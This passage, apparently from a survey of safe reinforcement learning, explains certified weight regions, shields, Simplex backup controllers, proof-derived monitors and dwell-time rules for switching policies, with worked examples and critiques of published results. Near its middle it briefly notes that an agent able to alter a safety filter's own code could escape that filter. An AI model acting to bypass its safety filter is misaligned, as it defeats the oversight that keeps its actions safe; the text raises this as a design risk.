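Under these conditions, all policies in the box share a certificate. From any state that is not unsafe, every policy in the box picks an action that cannot lead to an unsafe state. The set of states that are not unsafe is therefore invariant, and the learner may switch between policies in the box at any moment. But the theorem assumes that every safety-critical state has a safe action. The car two metres from the wall violates this assumption, since none of its actions avoids the crash for long. The designer has to find such irrecoverable states first and label them as unsafe, which is much of the work of finding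 an invariant set.

### Results on Frozen Lake

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The new task kept the grid but moved the holes. They compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained training and *elastic weight consolidation*, which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered on the original task. The table gives averages over ten training runs on a 4-by-4 grid.

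| Method | Share of safe trajectories, original task | Share of safety-critical states with a safe choice, original task | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained training | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unconstrained policy still chose safe actions in 88% of the safety-critical states, but one unsafe action on the agent's route is enough to put it in a hole. In a second environment, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, the policies from the two uncertified methods never picked up a poisoned apple in the test episodes on the original task. They still chose unsafe actions in about 7% of the safety-critical states, which a test based only on trajectories would have missed.

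The constraint reduced performance on the new task on larger grids. On an 8-by-8 version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the original task but reached the goal on the new one in only 88% of cases, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

The guarantee holds only if the set of states is finite, because the method checks every safety-critical one, and only if the agent always takes its most probable action. During training the agent samples actions from the policy's probabilities, so it can take an unsafe action even when its weights are inside the box. Anisimov and colleagues say that the method does not need full knowledge of how the environment behaves, but its labels already specify which actions in every state can lead to a hazard in one step, which is the most important part of that knowledge.

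Finally, the guarantee covers only the original task. The agent can still fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. To protect both tasks from then on, a designer would need a box for each, and the weights would have to stay where the boxes overlap. In the version that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for a series of tasks, the overlap gets smaller with each task, and the algorithm stops if nothing is left. If they keep some data from the old tasks, they can instead compute a new box around the current weights, but this requires another search.

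### One distance check for the whole network

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tests a simpler region, a ball around a controller already known to be safe. Scrivens proposes it as an alternative to learned classifiers. According to a theorem in a companion paper, under certain assumptions these classifiers cannot both keep the total risk bounded and continue to accept improvements.

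The radius of the ball is r = m/L. The *margin* m is the smallest distance between the safe controller's trajectories and any obstacle. The *Lipschitz constant* L limits how sensitive the trajectories are to the weights, so if the weights move by a distance d, no trajectory moves by more than L × d. The trajectories of any controller inside the ball therefore shift by less than L × r = m and cannot reach an obstacle. To check a proposed update, the gate only has to confirm that the new weights are less than r from the original ones.

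Scrivens's main example is a network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. The best of 5,000 random controllers had a margin of 0.3260. To estimate L, Scrivens changed the weights in 300 ways, took the largest effect on the trajectories per unit of change, and multiplied it by 2.5 as a precaution. This gave 44.57, so the radius is 0.3260/44.57 = 0.0073. All 200 controllers that Scrivens drew at random from the ball of this radius were safe in simulation. The distance check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the simulation.

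Both of Scrivens's papers are single-author preprints, and some of their claims do not hold up. One claim is that the gate accepted 500 out of 500 proposed changes, but these must have been small variations on one controller rather than 500 successive improvements. Each change had a length of about 0.005 in a random direction, so a controller that kept them all would have left the ball after about three.

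The sampled constant is also a weak basis for a proof. Sampling finds the steepest effect among the changes someone tried, so the true maximum may be higher, and the factor of 2.5 is a judgement about how much higher. For a network of the same size, Scrivens derives bounds of 112 and 3,227 by analysis. With a margin of 0.3260, they would give radii of 0.0029 and 0.0001, both smaller than 0.0073. Even the bound of 112 needs more support, because Scrivens obtains it from the sensitivity of the trajectories at the original controller. The proof needs a bound for every controller in the ball, and the paper does not show how that follows from the bound at the original controller.

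"Safe" is also defined narrowly. In the robot example it means that the robot avoids the obstacles on 100 fixed pairs of start and target, in simulations of 200 steps, or four seconds. The ball therefore gives no indefinite-horizon guarantee. The method doesn't extend easily to one, because L in the formula behind the figure of 3,227 grows exponentially with the length of the run, which shrinks the radius towards zero. Other tests used performance thresholds instead of physical safety criteria. A simulated robot arm had to earn an average reward of at least −20, and in the companion paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), the language model GPT-2 had to keep its error in predicting text below twice its initial level.

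The proof also compares whole trajectories, each produced by one unchanging controller. If an update arrives while the robot is moving, neither the old controller nor the new one produces the whole trajectory, so the proof covers only updates made between runs. SafeAdapt avoids this problem because it certifies the choice in each state separately.

### Endless updates with a ceiling on improvement

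A fixed region allows any number of updates, but the policy can never become better than the best one in the region. Each update can still improve on the last, but the gains must eventually shrink because their sum is limited. In one of Scrivens's experiments, 200 steps chosen to improve performance within one ball raised it by 2.95% on average. By then the controller had moved 95% of the radius, as far as the algorithm allowed.

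Scrivens's remedy is to move the ball each time training in it ends. The algorithm takes the best controller found there, measures its margin again in simulation, estimates a new L, and draws a new ball around that controller. The table shows three experiments with ten balls each. The margins and radii come from one run, and the gains are averages over five runs.

| Task | Margin, first to tenth ball | Radius, first to tenth ball | Average gain |
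|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding obstacles | 0.357 to 0.050 | 0.0499 to 0.0070 | 10.4% |
| Robot arm, reward threshold only | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.074 to 0.780 | 4.31 points of reward |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 0.046 to 0.001 | 0.084 to 0.005 | 3.21 points of reward |

The arm without obstacles is the favourable case because "safe" there meant getting enough reward. As the reward rose over the run, the margin and the radius grew too, though not from every ball to the next. With obstacles, the better routes ran closer to them, and the balls shrank. If the radii shrink fast enough, even infinitely many balls cover only a finite distance, so chaining does not always allow the unlimited improvement Scrivens describes. If each radius were half the previous one, the controller could never move more than twice the first radius from its starting point. In the arm's run with obstacles, the last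 four balls increased the controller's distance from the start only from 0.305 to 0.319, and the reward did not improve.

Scrivens also reports false acceptances in that experiment. One of the five runs accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks, and the reported average of 1.4 per run implies seven across all five. False acceptances are impossible if m and L are correct, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

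### Larger networks and a language model

Scrivens repeated the construction for seven networks with 84 to 17,408 weights. The radius based on the analytic L fell from 0.0090 for the smallest network to 0.00003 for the largest, while the radius based on the sampled L stayed between about 0.02 and 0.06. For the largest network, the sampled L was 8.5 and the analytic L was 6,533. The sampled value may be closer to the true one, but it is not a proven bound.

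Even if the radius stayed constant, each weight could move less in a larger network. A random change that moves each weight by about s has a total length of about s times the square root of the number of weights, so with 100 times as many weights, each can move only a tenth as far. In Scrivens's experiments, the permitted change per weight fell slightly faster than this.

The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights. Scrivens trained it with *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, here with about 1.26 million weights. The ball had a radius of 0.0110, which is the margin of 1.0 divided by the estimated L of 90.59. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball. After each of the 42 that left it, Scrivens tested the model on ten adversarial prompts. The model passed every time, and each version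 that passed became the centre of a new ball. By the end the model had moved 234 times the radius.

The proof does not apply to this setting. The margin of 1.0 appears to be the share of prompts that the model passed. That share jumps whenever one answer changes from acceptable to unacceptable, no matter how little the weights change, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

Scrivens's companion paper derives an analytic bound for LoRA and concludes that, at this scale, a ball has room for about two training steps. The derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the amount that all later layers can amplify a change. But the radii Scrivens reports for four networks all equal 0.3 divided by the product of the layer's own constant and the number of layers, which omits the amplification. With 28 layers, the correct radius is probably much smaller.

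Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts instead of ten. The balls let 151 of the 200 steps through without a test, which saved 7,550 prompt evaluations. The model failed 20 of the tests on the other 49 steps, and these were the only violations Scrivens found. The final version scored 0.98, which Scrivens counts as unsafe. If the gate had worked as described, the final model would have been inside a ball around a version that had passed, and therefore safe. Either a ball let an unsafe model through, or the run kept a change that had failed the test.

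## Certifying which actions are allowed and leaving the policy free

Proofs about a network's weights get weaker as the network grows. A safety filter avoids this problem by constraining the policy's actions instead of its weights. The designer works out which actions in each state keep the system inside a control-invariant set, and the filter replaces any other action before it reaches the actuators.

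The proof is the same induction as for a common certificate, but the policy doesn't appear in it. The policy can therefore be a network of any size, trained by any method, with weights that change at every step. The check covers one proposed action at a time, so it takes no more computation for a large policy than for a small one.

### The nearest allowed action

In the example x' = 1.2x + u, the safe set |x| ≤ 1 is control invariant because the action u = −1.2x takes any state to 0 in one step. An action is allowed if the next state lies between −1 and 1, so u must lie between −1 − 1.2x and 1 − 1.2x. At x = 1, that range is −2.2 to −0.2.

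The least intrusive filter applies the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. At x = 1 it passes −0.7 unchanged and turns −0.1 into −0.2. Without the filter, the policy k = 0.1 starting at x = 0.5 leaves the safe set on the eighth step. With the filter, the first seven steps are the same and bring the state to x ≈ 0.974. There the policy proposes about −0.097, which would take the state to 1.07, so the filter applies −0.169 instead and the state lands on 1. At every later step the policy proposes −0.1, the filter applies −0.2, and the state stays at 1.

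The filter also permits more actions than the certified range of k did. At x = 0.5, policies with k between 0.2 and 2.2 choose actions between −1.1 and −0.1, while the filter allows anything from −1.6 to 0.4. A learner behind the filter can therefore reach every behaviour that stays inside the set, including the best one, and its weights are not restricted to a certified region.

Engineers often describe the set with a *control barrier function* h, which is at least 0 inside the set and negative outside. In the discrete-time form that Wang and colleagues give, every state in the set must have some available action for which

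h(next state) ≥ β(h(current state)),

where β is a function that is 0 at 0 and increases from there. An ordinary barrier function puts its condition on the one action that the policy takes, whereas a control barrier function only requires that a suitable action exists. The choice of β limits how quickly the system may use up its margin. With h(x) = 1 − |x| and β(r) = r/2, the margin can at most halve in one step. At x = 0.5 the next state can then be no larger than 0.75, and the upper limit on u falls from 0.4 to 0.15. At x = 1 the margin is already 0 and the allowed range is −2.2 to −0.2, as before. A filter of this kind starts to correct earlier and more gently.

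When a continuous-time system's equations are linear in the action, finding the nearest allowed action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time. The problem is generally harder in discrete time.

### Weak actuators and the size of the set

The weak motor in the earlier hand-over example could deliver only |u| ≤ 0.1, and the policy that used it could hold only |x| ≤ 0.5. No other policy could hold a larger range with that motor, because from a positive x the smallest possible next state is 1.2x − 0.1, which is no larger than x only if x ≤ 0.5.

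The set |x| ≤ 1 is therefore not control invariant for this motor, and a filter built for it would at some point have no safe action to allow. At x = 1 the system needs an action of −0.2 or lower to stay in the set, which the motor cannot supply. A filter that intervened only when x was close to 1 would act too late.

Inside the smaller set, the filter still leaves a lot of freedom. At x = 0.5 it allows only the action −0.1, but wherever |x| is at most 1/3, it allows every action the motor can produce.

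Finding the set took one line of algebra here, but for real machines it is the hard part of the method. Wang and colleagues write that building a controller from a control barrier function is fairly straightforward, while finding the function is much more challenging and has no universal recipe. They add that actuator limits complicate the design.

### Shields computed from an abstract model

One way to compute the set is to solve a game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the resulting filter a *shield*. The designer supplies a safety rule, written in a formal language for statements about time, and a coarse finite-state model that covers everything the environment might do. The algorithm combines the two into a game in which the environment picks what happens next and the controller picks an action. It computes the winning region, the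 states from which the controller can obey the rule forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the shield obtained by solving it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, because three seconds at 2 litres a second add 6 litres, and a tank at 94 could reach 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because once closed the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out.

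The learner's task in this example is to save energy, and the shield's model doesn't include energy. The effort of building a shield depends on the rule and the coarse model, so details of the environment that don't affect safety don't increase it. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the coarse model.

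In one experiment, a simulated robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in a fixed order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In another, on a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Building the shield took 2 seconds for the first task and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the learners without a shield received negative rewards, and those with one tended to learn faster. In a third experiment, a neural network learned to drive a car around a block. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of training.

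### A verified backup controller

The *Simplex architecture*, which Sha and colleagues developed in control engineering, relies on a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe from a known set of states, the *recoverable region*, so it doesn't need a list of the allowed actions in every state. A complex controller normally runs the system. A decision module checks each action the complex controller proposes and switches to the backup if the action would take the system out of the recoverable region within one step. The backup can be slow or clumsy, since it only has to keep the system safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of "capability" from "authority", in which the learned controller proposes actions and the assurance mechanism decides whether they take effect.

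In the original design, the backup stayed in charge until someone switched the main controller back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for switching back, and retrains the main controller, a neural network, while the backup is in charge. During this time the network keeps proposing actions, which are not executed. A simulator works out where each action would have led, and the training algorithm penalises the unrecoverable ones.

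They tested this on a simulated rover driving to a target among 12 obstacles, with a backup that brakes as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. With a required clearance of 0.2 metres and 1 centimetre for blind spots, a state at top speed is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The network gets control back only when that distance reaches 0.81 metres, which prevents constant switching between the network and the backup.

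The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. Phan and colleagues then ran the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, ending a run whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable action. This happened in 100 runs before the updates and 8 afterwards, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. A further 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, which came from situations where the network had gone wrong. The backup's proof applied throughout and did not depend on the network improving.

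A verified backup is not always available. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof about the backup with checks made while the system runs, and prove that the resulting system is safe. The main controller and the backup can then both be neural networks. In one case study, networks steering groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented every collision.

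### Monitors taken from a machine-checked proof

Shields need a finite model, but the motion of a car or a train is continuous. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, model this motion with differential equations. They write the controller as a set of permitted choices, without specifying which one to take, and use a theorem prover to prove that any sequence of permitted choices is safe. Software turns the proof into two tests that run alongside the learner. The *controller monitor* tests whether a proposed action is permitted, and the *model monitor* tests whether the last observed movement fits the equations.

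Fulton and Platzer's example is a car that follows another car. It is always allowed to widen the gap, but it may close in only if enough room remains to reverse the approach in time. They trained a simple learning algorithm for 100,000 steps, with and without the monitors, then ran each policy from 12,848 starting positions. They repeated the experiment in an environment that departed from the model by shifting the car's position by 2 units in 5% of steps.

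| Training | Environment | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | as modelled | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | as modelled | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors | disturbed | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors | disturbed | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

Zero crashes is what their theorem predicts when the model is accurate. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored learner also fell behind less often, but in their counts it fell behind in more than five times as many cases. This does not mean that the monitors made the car timid, because among runs that did not end in a crash, the car fell behind in 97% without monitors and 96% with them. Both learners followed poorly, and the monitors mostly turned crashes into runs where the car fell behind.

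The theorem does not cover the disturbed environment, so the five crashes do not contradict it. By design, the algorithm lets the learner take any action when the model monitor reports a mismatch, on the reasoning that the model no longer identifies the safe ones. A Simplex system would hand control to its backup, although the proof for the backup also relies on a model. Fulton and Platzer found that rewarding the learner for returning to states where the model fits helped somewhat, reducing crashes from 41 to 34 when disturbances occurred in half of all steps.

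### Filters that change with the policy

A filter built on a cautious model stays restrictive even after the system has collected data that would justify allowing more actions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends Fulton and Platzer's approach so that the filter loosens as the agent learns about its environment, while the policy keeps learning.

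Their introductory example is a train that must stop before a certain point. Once per control cycle, the driver chooses to brake or accelerate. Accelerating is allowed only if the remaining track is long enough to accelerate for a full cycle and then brake to a halt. At 20 metres per second, with a one-second cycle and 1 metre per second squared for both acceleration and braking, that takes 241 metres, while braking at once takes 200. When the remaining track is between 200 and 241 metres, the shield overrides any attempt to accelerate.

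In the adaptive version, the train's exact response to a command is unknown. The proof covers any train whose response lies within certain bounds, and the shield uses the weakest braking that the current bounds permit. If the bounds guarantee braking of only 0.5 metres per second squared, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 400 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed braking to 0.8, stopping takes 250 metres, so the shield can let the train run faster for longer.

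Changing a filter while the system is running raises the hand-over problem again, because a state that was safe under the old filter might be unsafe under the new one. Feng and colleagues prevent this by requiring that tighter bounds can only enlarge the set of states that count as safe. Because the measurements are noisy, the bounds are correct only with a stated probability, so the whole guarantee is probabilistic. The agent can learn when to use its limited allowance for error, which Feng and colleagues believe no earlier method allows. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this line of work for environments with random outcomes.

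Another approach needs no correction step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) redefines the learner's actions so that every action it can choose is a safe movement. The method adds a variable for the distance left before each limit, which turns the safe set into a surface, and translates every action into a movement along that surface. It needs the robot's equations and smooth formulas for the limits, but no backup controller. A real robot used it to continue training its policy while playing air hockey. Under disturbances, the proof bounds the size of any violation but does not rule violations out.

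### Unsafe policies behind a working filter

A filter leaves the policy free to get worse. In the example, the policies k = 0.7 and k = 0.1 both stay in the safe set while the filter is on, so a record of violations alone would not distinguish them. If the filter fails or is switched off, k = 0.1 leaves the set.

Training behind a filter can produce such policies. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat an unsafe action that the learner proposed and the shield replaced. The algorithm can punish the proposed action, which teaches the learner to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that it always will. Or it can give the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned, in which case unsafe actions can become part of the best policy. They conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

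Phan and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated inverted pendulum, training policies for a million steps with two standard algorithms. In one version, a backup controller replaced every unrecoverable action and the algorithm learned only from the replacement. When they ran these policies from 1,000 random starts, every run produced an unrecoverable action, on average within about 15 steps, because the policies had never learned from such an action. In the other version, the algorithm kept the unrecoverable action as a training example with a large penalty, without executing it. Those policies completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing an unrecoverable action.

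The filter need not make the policy worse if the training algorithm learns from what the filter blocked. Developers can also count how often the filter intervenes. In the example, k = 0.7 never triggers the filter, while k = 0.1 triggers it at every step once the state reaches 1. Neither remedy certifies the policy, since 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a failure in about one run in 300. Without a certificate for the policy, which SafeAdapt aims to provide, the system depends on the filter for as long as it operates.

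### The cost of intervention

Replacing an action can prevent the policy from doing its job. Dawson and colleagues note that a controller that combines a safety condition with progress towards a goal can deadlock when no safe direction leads closer to the goal. For example, a robot with a wall between it and its target may stop even though a way around exists, because the nearest allowed action to "forward" is to stand still. Wang and colleagues warn that when a filter switches between the policy and a fallback at the edge of the set, a policy that keeps pushing towards the edge can cause rapid switching and erratic motion.

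In theory, learning can compensate for much of this. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an environment with a shield attached is another environment in which some actions have different effects. Algorithms guaranteed to find the best policy in ordinary environments therefore still find the best policy the shield permits, if the learner can observe the shield's internal state and the shield replaces actions according to a fixed rule. An adaptive shield changes its rule, so the argument doesn't directly apply while the shield is adapting.

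In the experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones, but the simulated worlds were small and the grid shields used exact models. With a less precise model, the filter has to forbid every action that might be dangerous. The resulting loss in performance depends on how uncertain the model is, a problem that adaptive shields address.

### Always having a safe action left

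A filter can replace an unsafe action only if a safe one exists. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm assumes that the monitor always permits at least one action. For a shield, this follows from the construction, because every winning state has an action that leads to another winning state, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows.

The property is easy to lose when several filters act on the same system. Suppose one filter protects the water tank's level and another enforces the three-second rule for the valve. If the policy opens the valve at 97 litres, the tank may hold 99 litres a second later. The level filter then requires the valve to be closed, while the valve filter requires it to stay open. Both filters enforce their own rules correctly, but no action satisfies both. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid the conflict by putting both rules into a single game, which gives the limit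 of 93.

The backup controller sets a similar limit in Simplex. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to patients with diabetes. An overdose can be dangerous, and the device cannot undo it. The only backup is to turn the pump off, so the decision module has to use a simulation of the patient to reject an unsafe dose before the patient receives it. If the simulation underestimates the effect of the dose, turning the pump off afterwards may not be enough.

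### What the filter measures and controls

The filter needs an accurate measurement of the state. Suppose the sensor in the example can be wrong by 0.05. At a true state of 1 it may show 0.95, for which the filter allows u = −0.14, and the next state is 1.06. Requiring the predicted next state to be at most 0.94 fixes this, because the filter then allows at most u = −0.2 at a reading of 0.95, and the true state stays at 1. But this works only if the designer has a correct bound on the sensor error. The rover's proof depends on a similar assumption, that no obstacle protrudes more than 1 centimetre into the gap between two neighbouring sensors.

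With cameras or text as input, the designer may have no such bound. In a test on the video game *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues' learner received only images of the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine has a depth gauge, but no instrument exists for many quantities that matter for safety. According to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a major drawback of existing formal methods is that they work only with states that people have described by hand. The paper tries to combine formal guarantees with learning from images.

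Finally, every action that can affect safety has to pass through the filter. Suppose the agent in the example could also add weight to the machine, which raises the coefficient 1.2 to 1.8. At x = 1 the filter would still allow u = −0.2, and the next state would be 1.6. To prevent this, the designer has to treat adding weight as an action and work out which combinations of added weight and u are allowed. The more ways an agent can act on its surroundings, such as by altering the filter's own code, the harder it is to know that the filter covers them all.

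## Issuing a new certificate for each version of the policy

With re-certification, the developer lets the policy change freely but proves that each new version is safe before using it. Unlike a safety filter, this method doesn't need a control-invariant set that the designer worked out in advance. It also doesn't limit how good the policy can become, as a certified box of weights does.

In the coin-toss example, a learner that must keep x² as its certificate has to keep k between 0.6 and 1.8. A learner allowed to issue a new certificate with each version can also try k = 0.5, which multiplies the state by 1.5 or −0.1 at each step. The size of the state then falls by 20% on average, so |x| is a valid supermartingale certificate for that policy.

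However, proving each version safe separately does not guarantee that switching between them is safe, as the example of alternating between policies A and B showed. Safety also depends on when the switches happen.

### Two stable policies that diverge together

Take a system whose state x is a pair of numbers (a, b), with

x' = 0.5x + Kx,

where K is a 2-by-2 matrix that the learner adjusts. With K = 0, the system halves both numbers at each step. Policy 1 also adds 2b to the next a, and policy 2 adds 2a to the next b. The closed loops are

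A1 = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and A2 = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]],

where the first row gives the next a and the second row the next b.

Either policy alone brings the state to zero. Under policy 1, b halves at every step, so it affects a less and less. Starting from (0, 1), a is 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.625 and 0.375 over the first six steps, and it keeps falling. Policy 2 behaves the same way with a and b exchanged. Each policy therefore has a Lyapunov function, and a developer who certified them separately would approve both.

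If the policies alternate at every step, the state goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.125) and about (4.5, 19.1). Policy 1 turns a large b into a large a, which policy 2 turns into an even larger b before a has had time to shrink. In the long run, each two-step cycle multiplies the state by about 4.49. No common certificate can cover both policies, because it would also prove that alternating between them is safe.

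If each policy stays for n steps before the other takes over, one full cycle multiplies the state by

(1 + 8n² + 4n√(4n² + 1)) / 4ⁿ.

| Steps under each policy | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.14 |

With four steps each, the system still diverges, but it takes about 2,400 steps to grow tenfold, so a short test would probably miss the problem. It converges with five steps each.

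### The dwell-time rule

The table covers only regular alternation. A learner may switch at irregular times, so the developer needs a minimum stay that is safe for every pattern of switching. Two certificates are enough to find one:

V1 = a² + 45b² and V2 = 45a² + b².

Under policy 1, each step reduces V1 to at most 45% of its previous value, and policy 2 does the same to V2. At any state, neither function is more than 45 times the other.

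Suppose the system follows policy 1 for τ steps and then switches to policy 2. By then V1 has fallen to at most 0.45^τ of its starting value, and at the switch V2 is at most 45 times V1. The active certificate's value just after the switch is therefore at most 45 × 0.45^τ times V1's starting value. This factor is 1.85 for τ = 4 and 0.83 for τ = 5, so if the system keeps each policy for at least five steps, the active certificate is lower after each switch than after the previous one.

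In general, if every certificate falls to at most a fraction ρ of its value at each step, and any two certificates differ by at most a factor μ at the same state, the dwell time has to satisfy

μρ^τ < 1, or τ > ln μ / ln(1/ρ).

In the example, the limit is about 4.8 steps. The rule also guarantees invariance indefinitely. If the active certificate starts at 1 or less, it never exceeds 1. Since V1 and V2 are both at least a² and at least b², a and b always stay between −1 and 1. However, the system has to start in a small region. Under policy 1, a² + 45b² ≤ 1 requires b to be within about 0.15 of zero.

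The required wait depends on which certificates the developer finds. With 32 in place of 45, each certificate's value halves at every step, and under the rule the developer must wait more than five steps. A poor pair of certificates makes the developer wait longer than the system requires.

Branicky (1998) gave a general form of this argument, with one Lyapunov function per mode of operation. Each function must fall while its mode is active, and whenever a mode returns, its function must start no higher than it did the last time. Hespanha and Morse (1999) showed that the dwell time only has to hold on average, so a system may sometimes switch quickly if longer stays compensate. But each extra switch can multiply the certificate's value by μ. In the example, allowing one early switch requires the certificate's starting value to be 45 times smaller.

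Nejati, Soudjani and Zamani extended the rule to random systems in *Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (2020). One of their tests has 500 linked units, each with two state variables and two modes. Each mode is stable on its own, but alternating them multiplies the unit's state by about 1.08 every two steps. Their formula adds a safety margin to the one above and gives a dwell time of three steps, and they report a probability of at least 86% that the whole network stays safe for 100 steps.

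The printed certificate does not support these two figures. From the state (0, 0), the first mode moves the state to about (−0.9, 0.5), where its certificate has a value of about 0.2. The paper's one-step condition allows an expected value of at most about 0.0001 there. The formula for the dwell time is still sound, but the example needs new constants. Even with valid constants, the bound would cover only a fixed number of steps and would weaken as that number grew.

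### Switching while learning

In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) enforce a dwell time, a minimum number of steps between controller switches. Their learner chooses among N candidate controllers without knowing future costs or disturbances. After each step, it reconstructs the effect of the disturbance, computes the cost each candidate would have incurred, and shifts its preference towards those with lower costs. It then proposes a controller. A separate component ignores the proposal if the last switch was fewer than τ steps ago.

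The paper proves that the state stays bounded for any sequence of proposals, so the safety argument does not depend on how well the learner chooses them. The waiting reduces performance only slightly. Over T steps, the expected extra cost compared with the best single candidate grows only in proportion to √(T log N), so the average extra cost per step goes to zero.

Their rule uses the size of the state instead of certificates. Under any candidate, the size after t steps is at most κρ^t times the starting size, plus a term for disturbances. The dwell time must exceed ln κ / ln(1/ρ). In the two-matrix example, κ ≈ 6.7 and ρ ≈ 0.67, which gives the same limit of 4.8 steps.

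The bound also gives developers a reason to keep each policy in place for longer than the minimum dwell time. With disturbances, and ignoring the effect of the initial state, the state can grow to roughly κ/(1 − κρ^τ) times the level that the disturbances could sustain under a single policy. With the example's constants, this factor falls from about 76 to about 17 when the dwell time τ increases from five steps to six.

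The proof requires a known system and candidates whose shared constants κ and ρ are known in advance. For a newly trained policy, someone must first establish these constants. If the learner estimates them from data, an error can make the dwell time too short. In the example, a learner that estimated that the certificates fall to 35% of their value each step, when they actually fall to 45%, would compute a dwell time of four steps, and the system would slowly diverge.

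Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, address this problem for linear systems with unknown dynamics. Their algorithm learns a controller for each mode and estimates how long to stay in that mode (the dwell time), and they prove bounds on the error of this estimate. Their motivating example is a doctor who moves a patient from one drug to another. The patient's response to each drug is unknown beforehand, and switching too early can destabilise the patient. Their safety requirement limits the expected squared size of the state between switches, but does not guarantee that an individual trajectory stays inside a safe set.

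An earlier paper, *Learn and Control while Switching* (Chekan and Langbort, 2022), considers a machine that switches between sets of actuators while it learns how they work. The method keeps the state bounded by requiring a minimum average time between switches (the dwell time), and it needs a stabilising policy to begin with. One application is a defence in which the machine switches actuators at random to hide its dynamics from attackers. More frequent switching strengthens this defence, but the stability proof limits how often the machine can switch.

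### Handing over a probabilistic certificate

The dwell-time rule relies on certificates whose values shrink by a fixed factor at each step. The value of a supermartingale certificate only must not rise on average, so it needs a different rule.

Scale all certificates so that their value is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and let V₀ be the first certificate's value at the start. At the k-th change of policy, compare the new certificate with the old one at the state the system is in. Suppose the new value exceeds the old one by at most e_k. Then

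probability of ever failing ≤ V₀ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …

The proof adds a reserve to the active certificate's value. The reserve starts at the sum of all the e_k. Between changes, the certificate's expected value does not rise and the reserve stays the same. At change k, the certificate rises by at most e_k and the reserve falls by e_k, so the total never rises in expectation. The total is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any unsafe state. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, which is V₀ plus the sum of the e_k. In terms of the gambler, each policy change gives her up to e_k dollars, and her chance of ever holding a dollar is at most her first stake plus all the gifts.

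With V₀ = 0.01 and a rise of 0.001 at every change, the bound reaches 100% after 990 changes and guarantees nothing from then on. If the first rise is instead 0.005 and each later one is half the previous one, the rises never total more than 0.01, so the chance of failure stays below 2% however many changes there are.

A developer can often keep the rises small by choosing when to switch. Suppose the coin-toss system runs under k = 0.7 with the certificate x², and the next version is k = 0.5 with the certificate |x|. Switching at |x| = 0.1 raises the certificate value from 0.01 to 0.1, which uses 0.09 of the reserve. Switching at |x| = 0.001 uses just under 0.001. Under k = 0.7, the state typically takes about ten steps to shrink that far. Waiting for the state to shrink serves the same purpose as a dwell time, but the switching condition depends on the state rather than on elapsed time.

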